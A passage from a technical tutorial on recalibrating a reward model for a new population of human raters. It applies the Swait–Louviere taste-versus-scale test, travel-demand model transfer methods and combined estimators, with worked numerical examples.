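Target 1 raters have the same tastes as the source raters but are less consistent, while Target 2 raters have different tastes. The best single scale factor is below 1 for both groups (0.50 for Target 1 and 0.66 for Target 2), so a value below 1 isn't enough to show that only consistency differs. A developer needs to test for a difference in tastes before trusting a refitted temperature on individual pairs.

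Researchers who compare the choices of patients, travellers or shoppers have the same problem. *Taste or Scale?* (2026), a paper on health preferences, warns that differences in how consistently groups decide can look like differences in what they value. Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere published a two-step test to distinguish the two in 1993, and choice modellers still use it.

### The two-step test

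Suppose an analyst has comparisons from both populations and has scored every response on $K$ attributes, such as detail and warmth. A logistic regression of the choices on the attribute differences gives one weight per attribute. Sawtooth Software's *Statistical Testing*, a textbook chapter on choice experiments, describes the procedure as four such regressions, each of which yields a log-likelihood (the logarithm of the probability that the fitted model gives to the observed choices):

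1. source comparisons alone, giving $LL_S$;
2. target comparisons alone, giving $LL_T$;
3. both together, with shared weights but a free relative scale $\mu$ that multiplies all the target's weights, giving $LL_\mu$;
4. both together, with shared weights and the same scale, giving $LL_P$.

To find $\mu$, the analyst multiplies the target's attribute differences by a trial value, refits the shared weights, and repeats with new values until the log-likelihood stops improving.

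The taste test compares the separate fits with the joint fit that has a free scale:

$$\lambda_{\text{tastes}} = -2\,\bigl[LL_\mu - (LL_S + LL_T)\bigr].$$

Separate fits always do at least as well as the joint fit, because they have more coefficients to adjust. If the populations share tastes, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom, the number of extra coefficients in the separate fits. The separate fits have $K$ weights each, or $2K$ in total, and the joint fit has $K$ weights and one relative scale, or $K+1$. If the statistic exceeds the critical value, the analyst concludes that tastes differ and stops.

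If shared tastes survive, the analyst tests whether the scales are equal:

$$\lambda_{\text{scale}} = -2\,(LL_P - LL_\mu).$$

The two joint fits differ only in $\mu$, so this statistic has $(K+1)-K = 1$ degree of freedom and a 5% critical value of 3.84.

Sawtooth Software gives $K+1$ degrees of freedom for the taste test. That is the number of parameters in the joint fit, but the degrees of freedom should be the difference in parameter count between the two fits. With two attributes, this mistake raises the critical value from 3.84 to 7.81. The test would then wrongly reject shared tastes only 0.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and it would miss more real differences.

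For the running example, suppose each population makes 600 comparisons, 200 on each pair, and the choices come out in exactly the expected proportions.

| | Coefficients | Source and Target 1 | Source and Target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood, separate fits | 4 | −708.2 | −644.2 |
| Log-likelihood, shared tastes and free scale | 3 | −708.2 | −670.9 |
| Log-likelihood, shared tastes and scale | 2 | −719.0 | −670.9 |
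| Taste statistic | | 0 | 53.5 |
| Scale statistic | | 21.6 | 0 |

For Target 1, sharing the weights does not worsen the fit, but forcing the scales to be equal clearly does, so the test indicates that the populations differ only in consistency. For Target 2, the taste statistic is far above the critical value of 3.84, which rejects shared weights and ends the test.

The order of the steps matters. For Target 2, the joint fit gives detail and warmth the same weight as a compromise between the two populations, and the best relative scale is exactly 1. An analyst who ran only the scale test would therefore get a statistic of zero and might conclude that the populations were identical.

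Studies often stop at the taste test. *Preferred Attributes of Care Pathways for Obstructive Sleep Apnoea* compared people diagnosed with the condition and undiagnosed people at high risk. The test statistics exceeded the critical value of 40.11 for 27 degrees of freedom, so the study analysed the two groups separately. The test extends to $G$ groups, with $(G-1)(K-1)$ degrees of freedom for $K$ coefficients. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* applied it to the first, middle and last batches of questions to check whether respondents' preferences stayed stable as they learned or grew tired. Its taste test had 40 degrees of freedom, matching the formula for three batches and 21 coefficients. A developer could check long rating sessions in the same way.

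### Adapting the test to a frozen reward model

Often the developer has the trained reward model and a target sample, but no source comparisons with attribute scores. The reward gap can then stand in for the source raters' tastes. The developer regresses the target raters' choices on the gap $d$ and on the attribute differences $z_1,\dots,z_J$, each measured as first response minus second:

$$\log\frac{P_{\text{target}}}{1-P_{\text{target}}} = k\,d + c_1 z_1 + \dots + c_J z_J.$$

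The attributes might be length, warmth and hedging (how often a response qualifies its claims). The regression has no constant, as with a single temperature.

If the target raters share the source raters' tastes, the gap already weights every quality as they do, so every $c$ is zero. A positive warmth coefficient means that target raters give warmth more weight, relative to the other qualities, than it has in the reward model. The joint test, which has $J$ degrees of freedom, compares this regression with one that contains only the gap. For three attributes, the critical value is 7.81.

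In the running example, the developer can add detail or warmth but not both. The gap is exactly detail plus half of warmth, so the regression could not separate the three. One added attribute gives one degree of freedom, the same as $K-1$ for $K = 2$. A real reward model responds to much more than a short list of attributes, so the developer can usually include the whole list, but the coefficients become unstable if the attributes are strongly correlated. *Who and What?* (2026), which regresses annotators' labels on features of the text and of the annotator, keeps only text features whose correlations with one another are below 0.5. It also includes interactions between text and annotator features, which show which annotators react differently to which text features.

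A nonzero coefficient can also come from a flaw in the reward model. If the model undervalues warmth even for its own raters, warmth will get a positive coefficient in any population. To separate such a flaw from a difference in tastes, the developer can collect fresh comparisons from the source population and run the Swait–Louviere test on both samples, with the gap and the $J$ attribute differences as regressors. A flaw that affects both populations equally then cancels out. Each separate fit has $J+1$ coefficients and the joint fit has $J+2$, so the taste test again has $J$ degrees of freedom.

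Counting words gives the length difference, but warmth and hedging need a grader, who should not know which response won. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a language model as the grader. The paper fits a similar regression, without a reward gap, to people's choices between a response that used their stored personal information and one that did not. A language model first proposed attributes that might explain the training participants' choices, and the study then tested the fitted weights on other participants. A developer who finds attributes by reading the target sample also needs to test them on different participants, because an attribute chosen to fit a set of choices will look significant in that set. The study also penalises large weights, which helps prediction, but the chi-squared critical values apply only to a fit without a penalty.

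Testing more attributes separately makes a false positive more likely. Sawtooth Software calculates that ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one, and thirty have a 79% chance. The developer should therefore run the joint test first and look at individual coefficients only if it rejects the hypothesis of shared tastes. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of attributes keeps the overall risk of a false positive near 5%, but the tests then miss more real differences.

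### What the test can miss

The developer needs only about 53 independent comparisons for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as Target 2's, if the sample covers pairs A, B and C evenly and the model includes warmth as a predictor alongside the gap. Adding two irrelevant attributes as well raises the number to about 73, because the test then has three degrees of freedom instead of one.

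Detecting smaller differences takes a larger sample, as does estimating the temperature precisely. With 50 raters, 20 comparisons each and a within-rater correlation of 0.05, the 1,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 513 independent ones. When $k$ is near 1, this sample gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a warmth coefficient of 0.22. A coefficient of that size moves pair C's win probability from 0.73 to 0.81, so the test would miss an eight-point error one time in five. With only 50 independent comparisons, the coefficient would have to be 0.72 for the test to have the same chance of detecting it, so a nonsignificant result from a sample of that size is almost no evidence of shared tastes. The coefficient's confidence interval is more useful than whether the result is significant, because the developer can convert both ends of the interval into win probabilities and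 see how large an undetected error could be.

The within-rater correlation also raises the false-positive rate, because the likelihood-ratio tests treat every comparison as independent. In this sample, a test at the nominal 5% level would reject shared tastes about 16% of the time when the populations do share them. Resampling whole raters gives standard errors that account for the correlation.

Many comparisons contain no direct information about a given attribute. *BA-DPO* (2026) records whether each response in MultiPref, a collection of human preference judgements, uses markdown formatting. Exactly one of the two responses uses it in only 26.4% of the judgements, and only these identify the effect of formatting. A target sample of 1,000 comparisons with the same mix would contain about 264 of them. The developer can include more pairs that differ in an attribute, especially pairs in which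 the warmer response has the lower reward. Such pairs help because no sample size could separate the effects of warmth and reward if the two always rose together.

The regression can only detect differences in the attributes it includes. Suppose the developer measures length but not warmth for Target 2, and length is unrelated to warmth. The length coefficient will be near zero, the fitted $k$ will be 0.66, and Target 2 will look like a group of less consistent raters. If warmer responses also tend to be longer, the length coefficient will be positive, and the developer will correctly detect a taste difference but attribute it to length instead of warmth.

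If tastes are shared, most target raters should prefer the response with the higher reward, however inconsistent they are. The developer can check this without a list by showing a few pairs to many raters and looking for clear reversals. If 100 Target 2 raters judge pair B, about 38 will pick the first response, which is 2.5 standard errors below half. New votes from source raters on the same pair can then show whether the reward model misjudged it. This check requires many answers, 100 for one pair in this example, and it misses taste differences that change the size of preferences without reversing them.

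Opposite tastes within the target population can also cancel out. Sawtooth Software points out that a brand can look unimportant on average when different buyers feel strongly in opposite directions. If half the target raters liked hedging and the other half disliked it just as much, the hedging coefficient would be close to zero, and the disagreement would lower $k$ instead.

### No scale without shared tastes

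Sawtooth Software notes that the two-step test can never show that both tastes and scale differ. In the model, a relative scale is defined only when the two sets of weights are proportional. If they aren't, the model doesn't determine how much of the difference is due to scale.

Target 2 weights detail at 0.5 and warmth at 1. Adding warmth to the source gap reproduces these weights exactly with $k = 0.5$ and a warmth coefficient of 0.75:

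$$0.5\,(\text{detail} + 0.5\,\text{warmth}) + 0.75\,\text{warmth} = 0.5\,\text{detail} + \text{warmth}.$$

Adding detail instead also reproduces them exactly, but with $k = 2$ and a detail coefficient of −1.5:

$$2\,(\text{detail} + 0.5\,\text{warmth}) - 1.5\,\text{detail} = 0.5\,\text{detail} + \text{warmth}.$$

Both regressions give the right probability on every pair, so no amount of data could distinguish them. Yet the same raters look half as consistent as the source raters in one and twice as consistent in the other. Any value of $k$ gives the same probabilities if the detail coefficient is $0.5-k$ and the warmth coefficient is $1-0.5k$.

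| Scale factor $k$ | Detail coefficient | Warmth coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | −1.5 | 0 |

A developer who leaves an attribute out of the regression assumes that both populations care about it equally, apart from scale. If the developer adds only warmth, detail sets the scale, and Target 2's weight on detail is half the source raters' weight. Warmth sets the scale if the developer adds only detail. A developer with outside reason to think that everyone values detail equally could justify $k = 0.5$, but the choices alone don't provide one.

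This ambiguity does not affect the taste test. The warmth coefficient in one regression and the detail coefficient in the other are both far from zero, and both regressions improve the log-likelihood by the same amount, so it is safe to conclude that tastes differ. The prediction should use the fitted $k$ together with its coefficients, and $k$ should not be reported on its own as a measure of how careful the target raters are.

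### The dispute over the generalized multinomial logit

Choice modellers have argued about a harder version of this problem, in which every person may have a different scale and different tastes and no recorded characteristic explains either. The usual model for such data, the mixed logit, gives each person a set of weights drawn from a distribution, in most applications a normal one. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* adds a personal scale. In the form that Hess and Rose discuss, person $n$ has the weights

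$$\theta_n = k_n\,\bar\beta + \bigl[\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,k_n\bigr]\,\eta_n,$$

where $\bar\beta$ is the average set of weights, $\eta_n$ is the person's own deviation from it, and $k_n$ is the person's scale, which averages 1. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how far the scale also stretches the deviation.

The case for the generalized model rests on how well it fits. "The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model" compares it with the mixed logit and with a model in which people differ only in scale, using ten data sets on choices such as medical tests, mobile phones, pizza deliveries and holidays. On two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters, the generalized model did best in seven data sets and the scale-only model in the other three, so the best model always included personal scales. Scale alone accounted for a larger share of the improvement in fit in the medical and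 mobile-phone data than in the rest. The paper tentatively suggests that people may differ more in consistency when the options are complex. If that is right, a panel comparing long technical answers would vary more in scale than one comparing short chats.

Hess and Rose accept that people differ in consistency but deny that these fits measure it. The data identify only the product $\theta_n$. A mixed logit that lets the weights correlate already allows for scale differences, because a person with a high scale has large weights on everything. Multiplying a normal distribution by a random scale changes its shape, and a better fit may only mean that the new shape suits the data.

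Hess and Rose tested this on 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in Denmark, who chose between routes that differed in travel time and cost. With correlated normal weights, adding a personal scale raised the log-likelihood by 306.7 for one extra parameter, which earlier work would have taken as strong evidence of differences in consistency. When they gave the weights a lognormal distribution instead, the improvement fell to 2.8. The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so a personal scale could no longer change the shape of the distribution. Since the two models were now mathematically equivalent, Hess and Rose attributed the remaining 2.8 to error in the simulation they used to fit them.

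This experiment is convincing about how to interpret the model, but it doesn't change how well the model fit the ten data sets. The model's developers acknowledged that it could be read as a more flexible distribution of weights, and a distribution that fits better is useful for predicting a win rate however it is interpreted. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the personal scales as a ranking of raters by reliability and discard those at the bottom, because they may simply care about something the analyst didn't measure. Hess and Rose recommend finding further evidence about scale from outside the choices, such as how engaged respondents were with the survey.

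### What repeated pairs add

When raters judge some pairs twice, the developer can tell whether a low $k$ comes from inconsistent raters or from disagreement between consistent ones. Disagreement can lower $k$ considerably. Suppose half the raters have a personal gap of 3 on some pair, so they pick the first response 95% of the time, and the other half have a gap of 0. Together they pick it 73% of the time. That corresponds to a gap of 0.98, so pooling alone has shrunk their average gap of 1.5 by a third.

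Let $p_i$ be the probability that rater $i$ picks the first response in a given pair, with mean $\bar p$ and variance $v$ across raters. If a rater's two answers are independent given $p_i$, then

$$\text{agreement with oneself} = 1 - 2\bar p(1-\bar p) + 2v,$$

$$\text{agreement between two raters} = 1 - 2\bar p(1-\bar p).$$

The rate at which raters agree with themselves on a repeated pair, minus the rate at which two different raters agree, is $2v$, where $v$ is the variance across raters in the probability of preferring a given response. This difference measures how much raters disagree with one another. On a pair that splits 73–27, two randomly chosen raters agree 61% of the time. If raters agree with themselves 95% of the time, most of the split comes from differences between raters.

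Repeats also help with Target 2. If all raters within a population have the same probabilities, source raters repeat their answers 79%, 53% and 61% of the time on pairs A, B and C, an average of 64%. For Target 2 the figures are 61%, 53% and 79%, with the same average. Target 1 averages 55%. Averaged over these pairs, Target 2's raters are therefore as consistent as the source raters, which the fitted $k$ of 0.66 concealed. But they would look less consistent to a developer who repeated only pair A, and more consistent to one who repeated only pair C. Repeats can distinguish inconsistency from disagreement, but not a rater's scale from the strength of the rater's preferences.

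Under this measure of consistency, distinguishing Target 1's 55% from the source raters' 64% with 80% power takes about 420 repeated judgements from each population. On pair A alone, where the gap is large, about 95 are enough. The repeated pairs should therefore have large gaps, and those gaps should come from several attributes.

*How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* isolates a single person's inconsistency. One subject repeatedly chose the redder of two coloured boxes on a screen, so neither tastes nor disagreement between people could affect the results. In one experiment, the subject judged each of 61 colour differences 100 times and was wrong in 9% of trials. In another, the errors produced a logistic curve much like the one used in reward models. The subject also chose the left-hand box about 60% of the time, although the redder box appeared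 equally often on each side. A rater with this habit repeats more answers when the layout stays the same and fewer when it changes, so the developer should swap the sides in half of the repeats.

Researchers have only recently begun to measure such inconsistency in preference data for language models. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. If every pair were alike and raters had to choose a side, this rate would mean that a rater picks the favoured response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4. Agreement was 73.9% when the rater had first called a response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Raters would be expected to agree with themselves more often when their first preference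 was stronger, but with 46 and 29 judgements in the two groups, the difference could easily be due to chance. The 68.0% is also uncertain by at least 10 percentage points either way.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two existing data sets in which people rated single items from 0 to 100. In PRISM, a collection of ratings of chatbot responses, they found 683 cases in which the same annotator rated two nearly identical items, and the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. One annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where annotators rated how harmful prompts were, 36% of the pairs differed by at least 15 points, but the paired prompts were less similar, so some of the gaps may reflect real differences between prompts. Neither percentage can be converted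 into a scale factor for comparisons, because people can shift their use of a rating scale without changing which response they prefer.

Two of their findings make it harder to treat inconsistency as a single multiplier. In PluriHarms, the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, which leads Ghafouri and colleagues to conclude that inconsistency is directional and not just symmetric noise. Careless answers could produce part of this pattern, since random ratings average about 50 and would pull down the mean for prompts that most people rate as very harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues also point out that repeated ratings cannot reveal differences of interpretation. A rater who always reads "helpful" as "emotionally supportive" will be perfectly consistent. Target 2 might consist of such raters, and the warmth coefficient would look the same as if they preferred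 warmth. The distinction matters if the developer later changes the instructions, because new wording may change how raters interpret them but would not change their tastes.

Other recent work suggests that disagreement between people is often the larger part of the variation in labels. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) divides this variation into differences between items, differences between annotators, and particular annotators' reactions to particular items. In its case study, annotators' stable tendencies and their consistent reactions to particular items explained more of the disagreement than ambiguous items did.

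*RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a benchmark of how people want household robots to behave, repeats 20 of its 1,800 scenarios for each participant and gives more weight to participants whose answers stay the same. This weighting makes sense for a benchmark meant to record settled preferences. A developer estimating the win rate in a target population should not copy it, because that win rate includes the choices of inconsistent people, and giving them less weight would push the estimate away from one half.

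## Refitting more than the temperature when tastes differ

When the test rejects shared tastes, no single scale factor can correct the win probabilities, and the developer has to re-estimate some of the weights behind the reward as well as the temperature. Each extra parameter can remove some of the bias from using the source raters' tastes, but it also adds sampling error because it has to be estimated from the same small target sample.

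| What the target sample re-estimates | Number of parameters | Preferences the refit can reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | None |
| One scale factor | 1 | None |
| One scale factor per group of attributes | One per group | Those that trade one group off against another |
| A scale factor and a few taste coefficients | One plus the number of attributes | Those that depend on the chosen attributes |
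| Weights on a small set of reward components | One per component | Those that the components can express |
| The whole reward model | Millions or billions | Any, with enough data |

Scale factors of 0.5 for detail and 2 for warmth would correct Target 2 exactly, including the reversed preference on pair B. But an ordinary reward model returns a single number that can't be split into detail and warmth. A developer with such a model can keep the reward gap and add taste coefficients, using the same regression that tested for taste differences.

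Transport planners have worked on this problem since the 1970s. To predict how many commuters would use a new bus line, a city needs a model of how people choose between car, bus and train. It often can't afford a survey large enough to estimate one, so it borrows another city's model and adjusts it with a small local sample.

### Transfer methods from travel demand modelling

Rossi and Bhat (2014), in *Guide for Travel Model Transfer*, a handbook for the US Federal Highway Administration, describe five methods. Naive transfer uses the source coefficients unchanged. Transfer scaling multiplies all of them by one factor $\mu$, which the planner estimates from target data together with a new constant $\alpha_i$ for each alternative:

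$$V_i = \alpha_i + \mu\,(\beta_1 x_{1i} + \dots + \beta_K x_{Ki}).$$

Here $V_i$ is the utility of alternative $i$, the $x$'s are its attributes and the $\beta$'s are the source coefficients. Refitting one temperature is transfer scaling without the constants. Xie, Hillel and Jin (2021) point out in *An Early Stopping Bayesian Data Assimilation Approach for Mixed-Logit Estimation* that the main limit of transfer scaling is that it keeps the ratios between coefficients the same.

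Bayesian updating can change the ratios. The planner estimates every coefficient afresh on the target sample, then averages each new estimate $\hat\beta_T$ with the source estimate $\hat\beta_S$, weighting both by the inverse of their squared standard errors:

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\hat\beta_S/s_S^2 + \hat\beta_T/s_T^2}{1/s_S^2 + 1/s_T^2}.$$

Inverse-variance weighting treats the two estimates as noisy measurements of the same quantity. The combined transfer estimator drops that assumption by replacing the source variance $s_S^2$ with $s_S^2 + (\hat\beta_S-\hat\beta_T)^2$, so the source receives less weight the further apart the two estimates are.

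Joint estimation fits one model to both the source choices and the target choices. The planner decides which coefficients the two populations share and which can differ. For a reward model, this requires the source comparisons. Bayesian updating and the combined estimator require standard errors for the source coefficients. A developer who has only downloaded a reward model has neither the comparisons nor the standard errors.

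Rossi and Bhat warn against borrowing only some of a model's coefficients, because the estimate for one variable depends on which other variables are in the model. The same applies to taste coefficients. A warmth coefficient fitted alongside one reward model's gap measures only the effect of warmth that the gap doesn't capture, so it can't be reused with a different reward model.

#### Why unlabelled responses have no constants

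Travel alternatives have names, so the constant for the bus measures how much people like or dislike buses for reasons the model leaves out, and this can differ between cities. For two unlabelled responses, "first" refers only to a position on the screen, so a constant causes the same inconsistency as the intercept in Platt scaling. Attribute coefficients don't cause it, because swapping the responses reverses the warmth difference along with the reward gap.

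A constant does make sense if the first response always comes from a new language model and the second from an old one. It then measures how much target raters like the new model for reasons the reward gap doesn't capture. Suppose pairs A, B and C are like this. Adding −0.42 to every source gap reproduces Target 2's average win rate of 0.66 exactly, but the win probabilities it gives for the three pairs, 0.83, 0.52 and 0.64, are off by 10, 14 and 24 percentage points. The constant also applies only to these two language models, so a comparison with a third model would need a new constant.

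### Measuring how much of a model transfers

The transfer index compares a borrowed model with one estimated on target data:

$$\text{transfer index} = \frac{LL_{\text{borrowed}} - LL_0}{LL_{\text{local}} - LL_0}.$$

All three log-likelihoods are computed on the target population's choices. $LL_0$ comes from a model that uses only each alternative's overall share of those choices. An index of 1 means the borrowed model fits as well as the local one, 0 means it fits no better than the overall-shares model, and a negative index means it fits worse than the overall-shares model.

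For unlabelled responses, the equivalent of $LL_0$ is a 50–50 guess, which has a log loss of 0.693. The index is then 0.693 minus the borrowed model's log loss, divided by 0.693 minus the local model's log loss. For Target 1, the index is 0.21 with the source model unchanged and 1 after refitting one temperature. For Target 2, it rises only from 0.42 to 0.52. Before refitting, the source model fits Target 2 better, even though refitting the temperature fully corrects the model only for Target 1.

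#### From Amsterdam to Manchester

Kavta, Bösehans and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the spatial transferability of mode choice models*, used an Amsterdam model to predict choices in Manchester. They asked 358 people in Amsterdam and 337 in Manchester to choose between their current way of commuting, a shared electric car and a shared electric bike in each of six hypothetical situations. They then applied the Amsterdam model to Manchester unchanged, with a new scale, with new constants, and with both.

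Their three measures were a test of whether the two cities had the same coefficients, the transfer index, and the relative error in each travel mode's predicted share. The test rejected equal coefficients. The table gives the other two measures for a mixed logit in which preferences for shared cars and bikes vary from person to person.

| Adjustment | Transfer index | Error in predicted shares |
|---|---|---|
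| None | 0.60 | 3.18 |
| New scale | 0.72 | 2.87 |
| New constants | No significant improvement | 0.14 |
| New scale and constants | 0.75 | 0.13 |

New constants almost eliminated the error in the shares but hardly improved predictions of individual choices.

The index values for the mixed logit are doubtful, however. Kavta and colleagues list a log-likelihood of −1,395 for both the borrowed mixed logit and the borrowed plain logit. The local models reach −1,048 and −1,034. In Manchester, people chose the three options 79%, 9% and 12% of the time over 2,022 choices, which implies an $LL_0$ of about −1,330. The unadjusted index should therefore be about −0.2 for both models, but the paper gives −0.3 for the plain logit and 0.60 for the mixed logit. Unless the mixed logit had a different baseline, the log-likelihoods don't support the claim that it transferred well. Scaling helped both models,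 and raised the plain logit's index from −0.3 to −0.1.

The individual coefficients show how a single scale factor can hide differences in taste. Judging by the scaled coefficients, the fitted factor was about 0.6, so it shrank all of Amsterdam's weights. But Manchester's respondents were more sensitive than Amsterdam's to several attributes, including the cost of a shared bike and the time needed to reach one. The weight on bike cost was −0.47 in Amsterdam and −1.35 in Manchester, and scaling changed Amsterdam's weight to −0.27, further from Manchester's. Other coefficients had opposite signs in the two cities. In the plain logit, people aged 35 or under were more likely than others to choose a shared car in Amsterdam but less likely in Manchester. A single scale factor can shrink such a coefficient but can't reverse its sign, so the result is the same kind of compromise as the 0.66 for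 Target 2.

#### Partial scaling and other early tests

Early tests of partial scaling ranged from using no scale factors to re-estimating the whole model. The results supported using a small number of factors, with separate ones for the constants, for attributes such as travel time and for personal characteristics. Sometimes one factor was enough. According to a literature review in the National Academies' *Travel Demand Forecasting* (2012), Gunn and colleagues (1985) moved a model of shopping and personal-business trips between two neighbouring Dutch regions and found that scaling all its coefficients by the same amount worked about as well as estimating a separate model for each region.

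The review also shows that a borrowed model can be useful even when a test detects different tastes. Koppelman and Wilmot (1982) transferred commuting models among three sectors of the Washington, D.C., area. They rejected the hypothesis that the coefficients were equal, yet the borrowed models provided close to 80% of the information in the local ones. Badoe and Miller (1995) applied a 1964 model of Toronto commuters to 1986 data. It achieved at least 76% of the local model's improvement in fit, and new constants and a new scale raised this to 84%. Koppelman and Wilmot recommended judging whether a statistical difference matters by the size of the prediction errors the planner can accept, and the same advice applies to taste coefficients.

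### When to borrow a coefficient

Suppose the source coefficient on some attribute is 1.0 with a standard error of 0.05, and a small target sample gives an estimate of 0.4 with a standard error of 0.3. Bayesian updating gives the source estimate a weight of $1/0.05^2 = 400$ and the target estimate a weight of $1/0.3^2 \approx 11.1$:

$$\frac{400 \times 1.0 + 11.1 \times 0.4}{400 + 11.1} \approx 0.98.$$

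The combined estimator adds the squared difference of $0.6^2 = 0.36$ to the source variance of 0.0025. The source weight falls to $1/0.3625 \approx 2.76$, and the result is

$$\frac{2.76 \times 1.0 + 11.1 \times 0.4}{2.76 + 11.1} \approx 0.52.$$

For two responses that differ by two units of this attribute and nothing else, the corresponding win probabilities are 0.88 and 0.74.

The choice between them depends on whether the populations share this coefficient. The difference of 0.6 has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.05^2+0.3^2} \approx 0.30$, so it is nearly two standard errors from zero. If the true coefficients were equal, a difference this large would occur only about 5% of the time. Bayesian updating has a lower mean squared error than the target estimate alone only if the true difference is below 0.30, and the best available estimate of that difference is 0.6. The combined estimate of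 0.52 is therefore more trustworthy here.

The Bayesian estimate would also be far too certain, with a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% interval from 0.89 to 1.08. That precision comes almost entirely from the source raters. Collecting more target data corrects the bias only slowly. If the target estimate were still 0.4 but had a standard error of 0.1, the difference between the source and target estimates would be more than five standard errors from zero. Bayesian updating would still give 0.88, while the combined estimator would give 0.42.

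The estimate of 0.52 is still rough, because the squared difference overstates the bias. Even two identical populations give different estimates by chance. Subtracting the expected contribution of chance, $0.05^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.0925$, from the squared difference of 0.36 raises the combined estimate to 0.55. *The Combined Estimator Approach to Model Transferability and Updating* (Ben-Akiva, Bulduc and Pene, 1995) shows that the combined estimator is more accurate than the target estimate alone when the bias is relatively small, and proposes a test for when this is so. When the bias is large, the target estimate alone is the better choice.

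Strong outside evidence that tastes agree would justify an estimate closer to 0.98. The developer might reasonably attribute most of the difference to chance if the attribute were factual accuracy and both populations were nurses in neighbouring hospitals, but would have little reason to do so if the attribute were warmth and the populations lived in different countries.

### When source data stop helping

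Sanko (2020), in *Criteria for selecting model updating methods for better temporal transferability*, tested all these methods except naive transfer on commuters in Nagoya, Japan. He fitted the models to household survey data from 1971, 1981 and 1991 and tested their forecasts on 10,000 trips from 2001. He paired an older survey with a more recent one and drew between 100 and 10,000 observations from each, never drawing more from the recent survey than from the older one. He repeated each draw 1,000 times. He also fitted a model to the recent observations alone, which corresponds to discarding the source data.

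A model fitted only to recent data did surprisingly well. It most often gave the best forecast once it had 300 to 500 recent observations, a threshold that depended on the pair of surveys but little on the number of older observations. None of the methods that also used older data forecast significantly better than it did at any sample size. With fewer recent observations, joint estimation most often forecast best. Transfer scaling did so when the older sample was large and the two surveys were from 1981 and 1991, between which travel habits had changed little.

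Bayesian updating ranked last, and adding older data usually made its forecasts worse, because it averages old and new coefficients even when they differ greatly. With 10,000 observations from each year, the estimated coefficient on travel time was −0.61 for 1971 and −1.81 for 1981. Bayesian updating averaged these to −1.09, but by 2001 the coefficient had fallen further, to −2.60. The combined estimator gave −1.81 because it put almost no weight on the 1971 estimate when the difference was this large.

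Separate scale factors improved predictions in the same data. When Sanko fitted one factor for the change from 1971 to 1981, it was 1.27. When he estimated the two years jointly with separate factors, the factor was 3.34 for travel time but 1.24 for personal characteristics such as age and sex. The log-likelihood on the 2001 trips was −5,672 with one factor and −5,317 with two. The model fitted only to 1981 data did better than both, at −5,225.

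The National Academies review concludes that there is no consensus on the best method. Rossi and Bhat expect Bayesian updating to transfer better than scaling, and the review cites a study of Sydney commuters that found this. But the review also reports that Badoe and Miller refused to recommend Bayesian updating, and that Santoso and Tsunokawa (2005) found no tangible improvement over naive transfer in Ho Chi Minh City. Differences in bias could explain much of the disagreement, because Bayesian updating is accurate only when the two sets of coefficients are nearly equal.

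Sanko cautions that his sample sizes may not apply elsewhere. His model had only eight coefficients, including two constants, whereas a reward model responds to far more qualities than anyone could list. A developer who replaced the reward model with one fitted only to warmth and length would lose everything the original had learned about accuracy and relevance. A better equivalent of using only recent data is to keep the reward gap as one variable and estimate its coefficient and the taste coefficients freely from the target sample. The resulting model has about as many parameters as Sanko's, so a few hundred independent comparisons might be enough.

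### Choosing how much to refit

Medical statisticians face a similar choice when they adapt a clinical prediction model to a new hospital. They can keep the original model, change its intercept, change both its intercept and slope, or re-estimate every coefficient. They can choose among these options with a closed testing procedure, which first compares the original model with the fully re-estimated one. If the difference is not significant, they keep the original. Otherwise, they compare each simpler update with full re-estimation, starting from the simplest, and choose the first one that does not fit significantly worse. Because they change the model only if the first test is significant, they change an already correct model only about 5% of the time.

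Without an intercept, a reward model can be left as it is, refitted with one scale factor, or refitted with a scale factor and taste coefficients. The table gives the expected test statistics for 300 independent comparisons split evenly among pairs A, B and C, with warmth as the only added attribute.

| Comparison with the full refit | 5% critical value | Target 1 | Target 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.99 | 24 | 54 |
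| One scale factor | 3.84 | 0 | 45 |
| Choice | | One scale factor | Scale factor and warmth coefficient |

The procedure makes the right choice for both populations. With only 30 comparisons, the opening statistics would be about 2.4 and 5.4, and the procedure would keep the original model in both cases, even though that model's prediction for pair A is 15 percentage points too high for either population. With a small sample, the procedure therefore tends to keep the original model even when it is badly wrong. As in the taste test, the developer has to allow for the correlation between answers from the same rater.

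A penalty avoids this all-or-nothing choice. The developer includes every plausible attribute and adds a term to the log loss that pulls $k$ toward 1 and the taste coefficients toward zero. The fitted model stays close to the source model when there is little target data and moves away as evidence accumulates. A quadratic penalty is equivalent to Bayesian updating with a chosen standard error for the source values. The developer can choose the penalty's strength by holding out some target raters in turn and checking which strength best predicts their choices. As with the squared difference in the combined estimator, the target data then determine how much weight the source receives.

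### Changing the reward model

A short list of attributes can leave out the quality on which the populations differ. The remaining options change the reward itself, either by recombining learned components or by training the model further.

#### Low-rank rewards

A low-rank, or factorised, reward model expresses the reward for group $g$ as a weighted sum of a few components:

$$r_g(x,y) = w_{g1}\,\phi_1(x,y) + \dots + w_{gR}\,\phi_R(x,y),$$

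where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the response. All groups share the components $\phi$, but each has its own weights $w$. The developer learns the components from a large set of source comparisons in which many raters are identified, then freezes them. Adapting to a new group requires only a logistic regression of its choices on the differences in the $R$ components.

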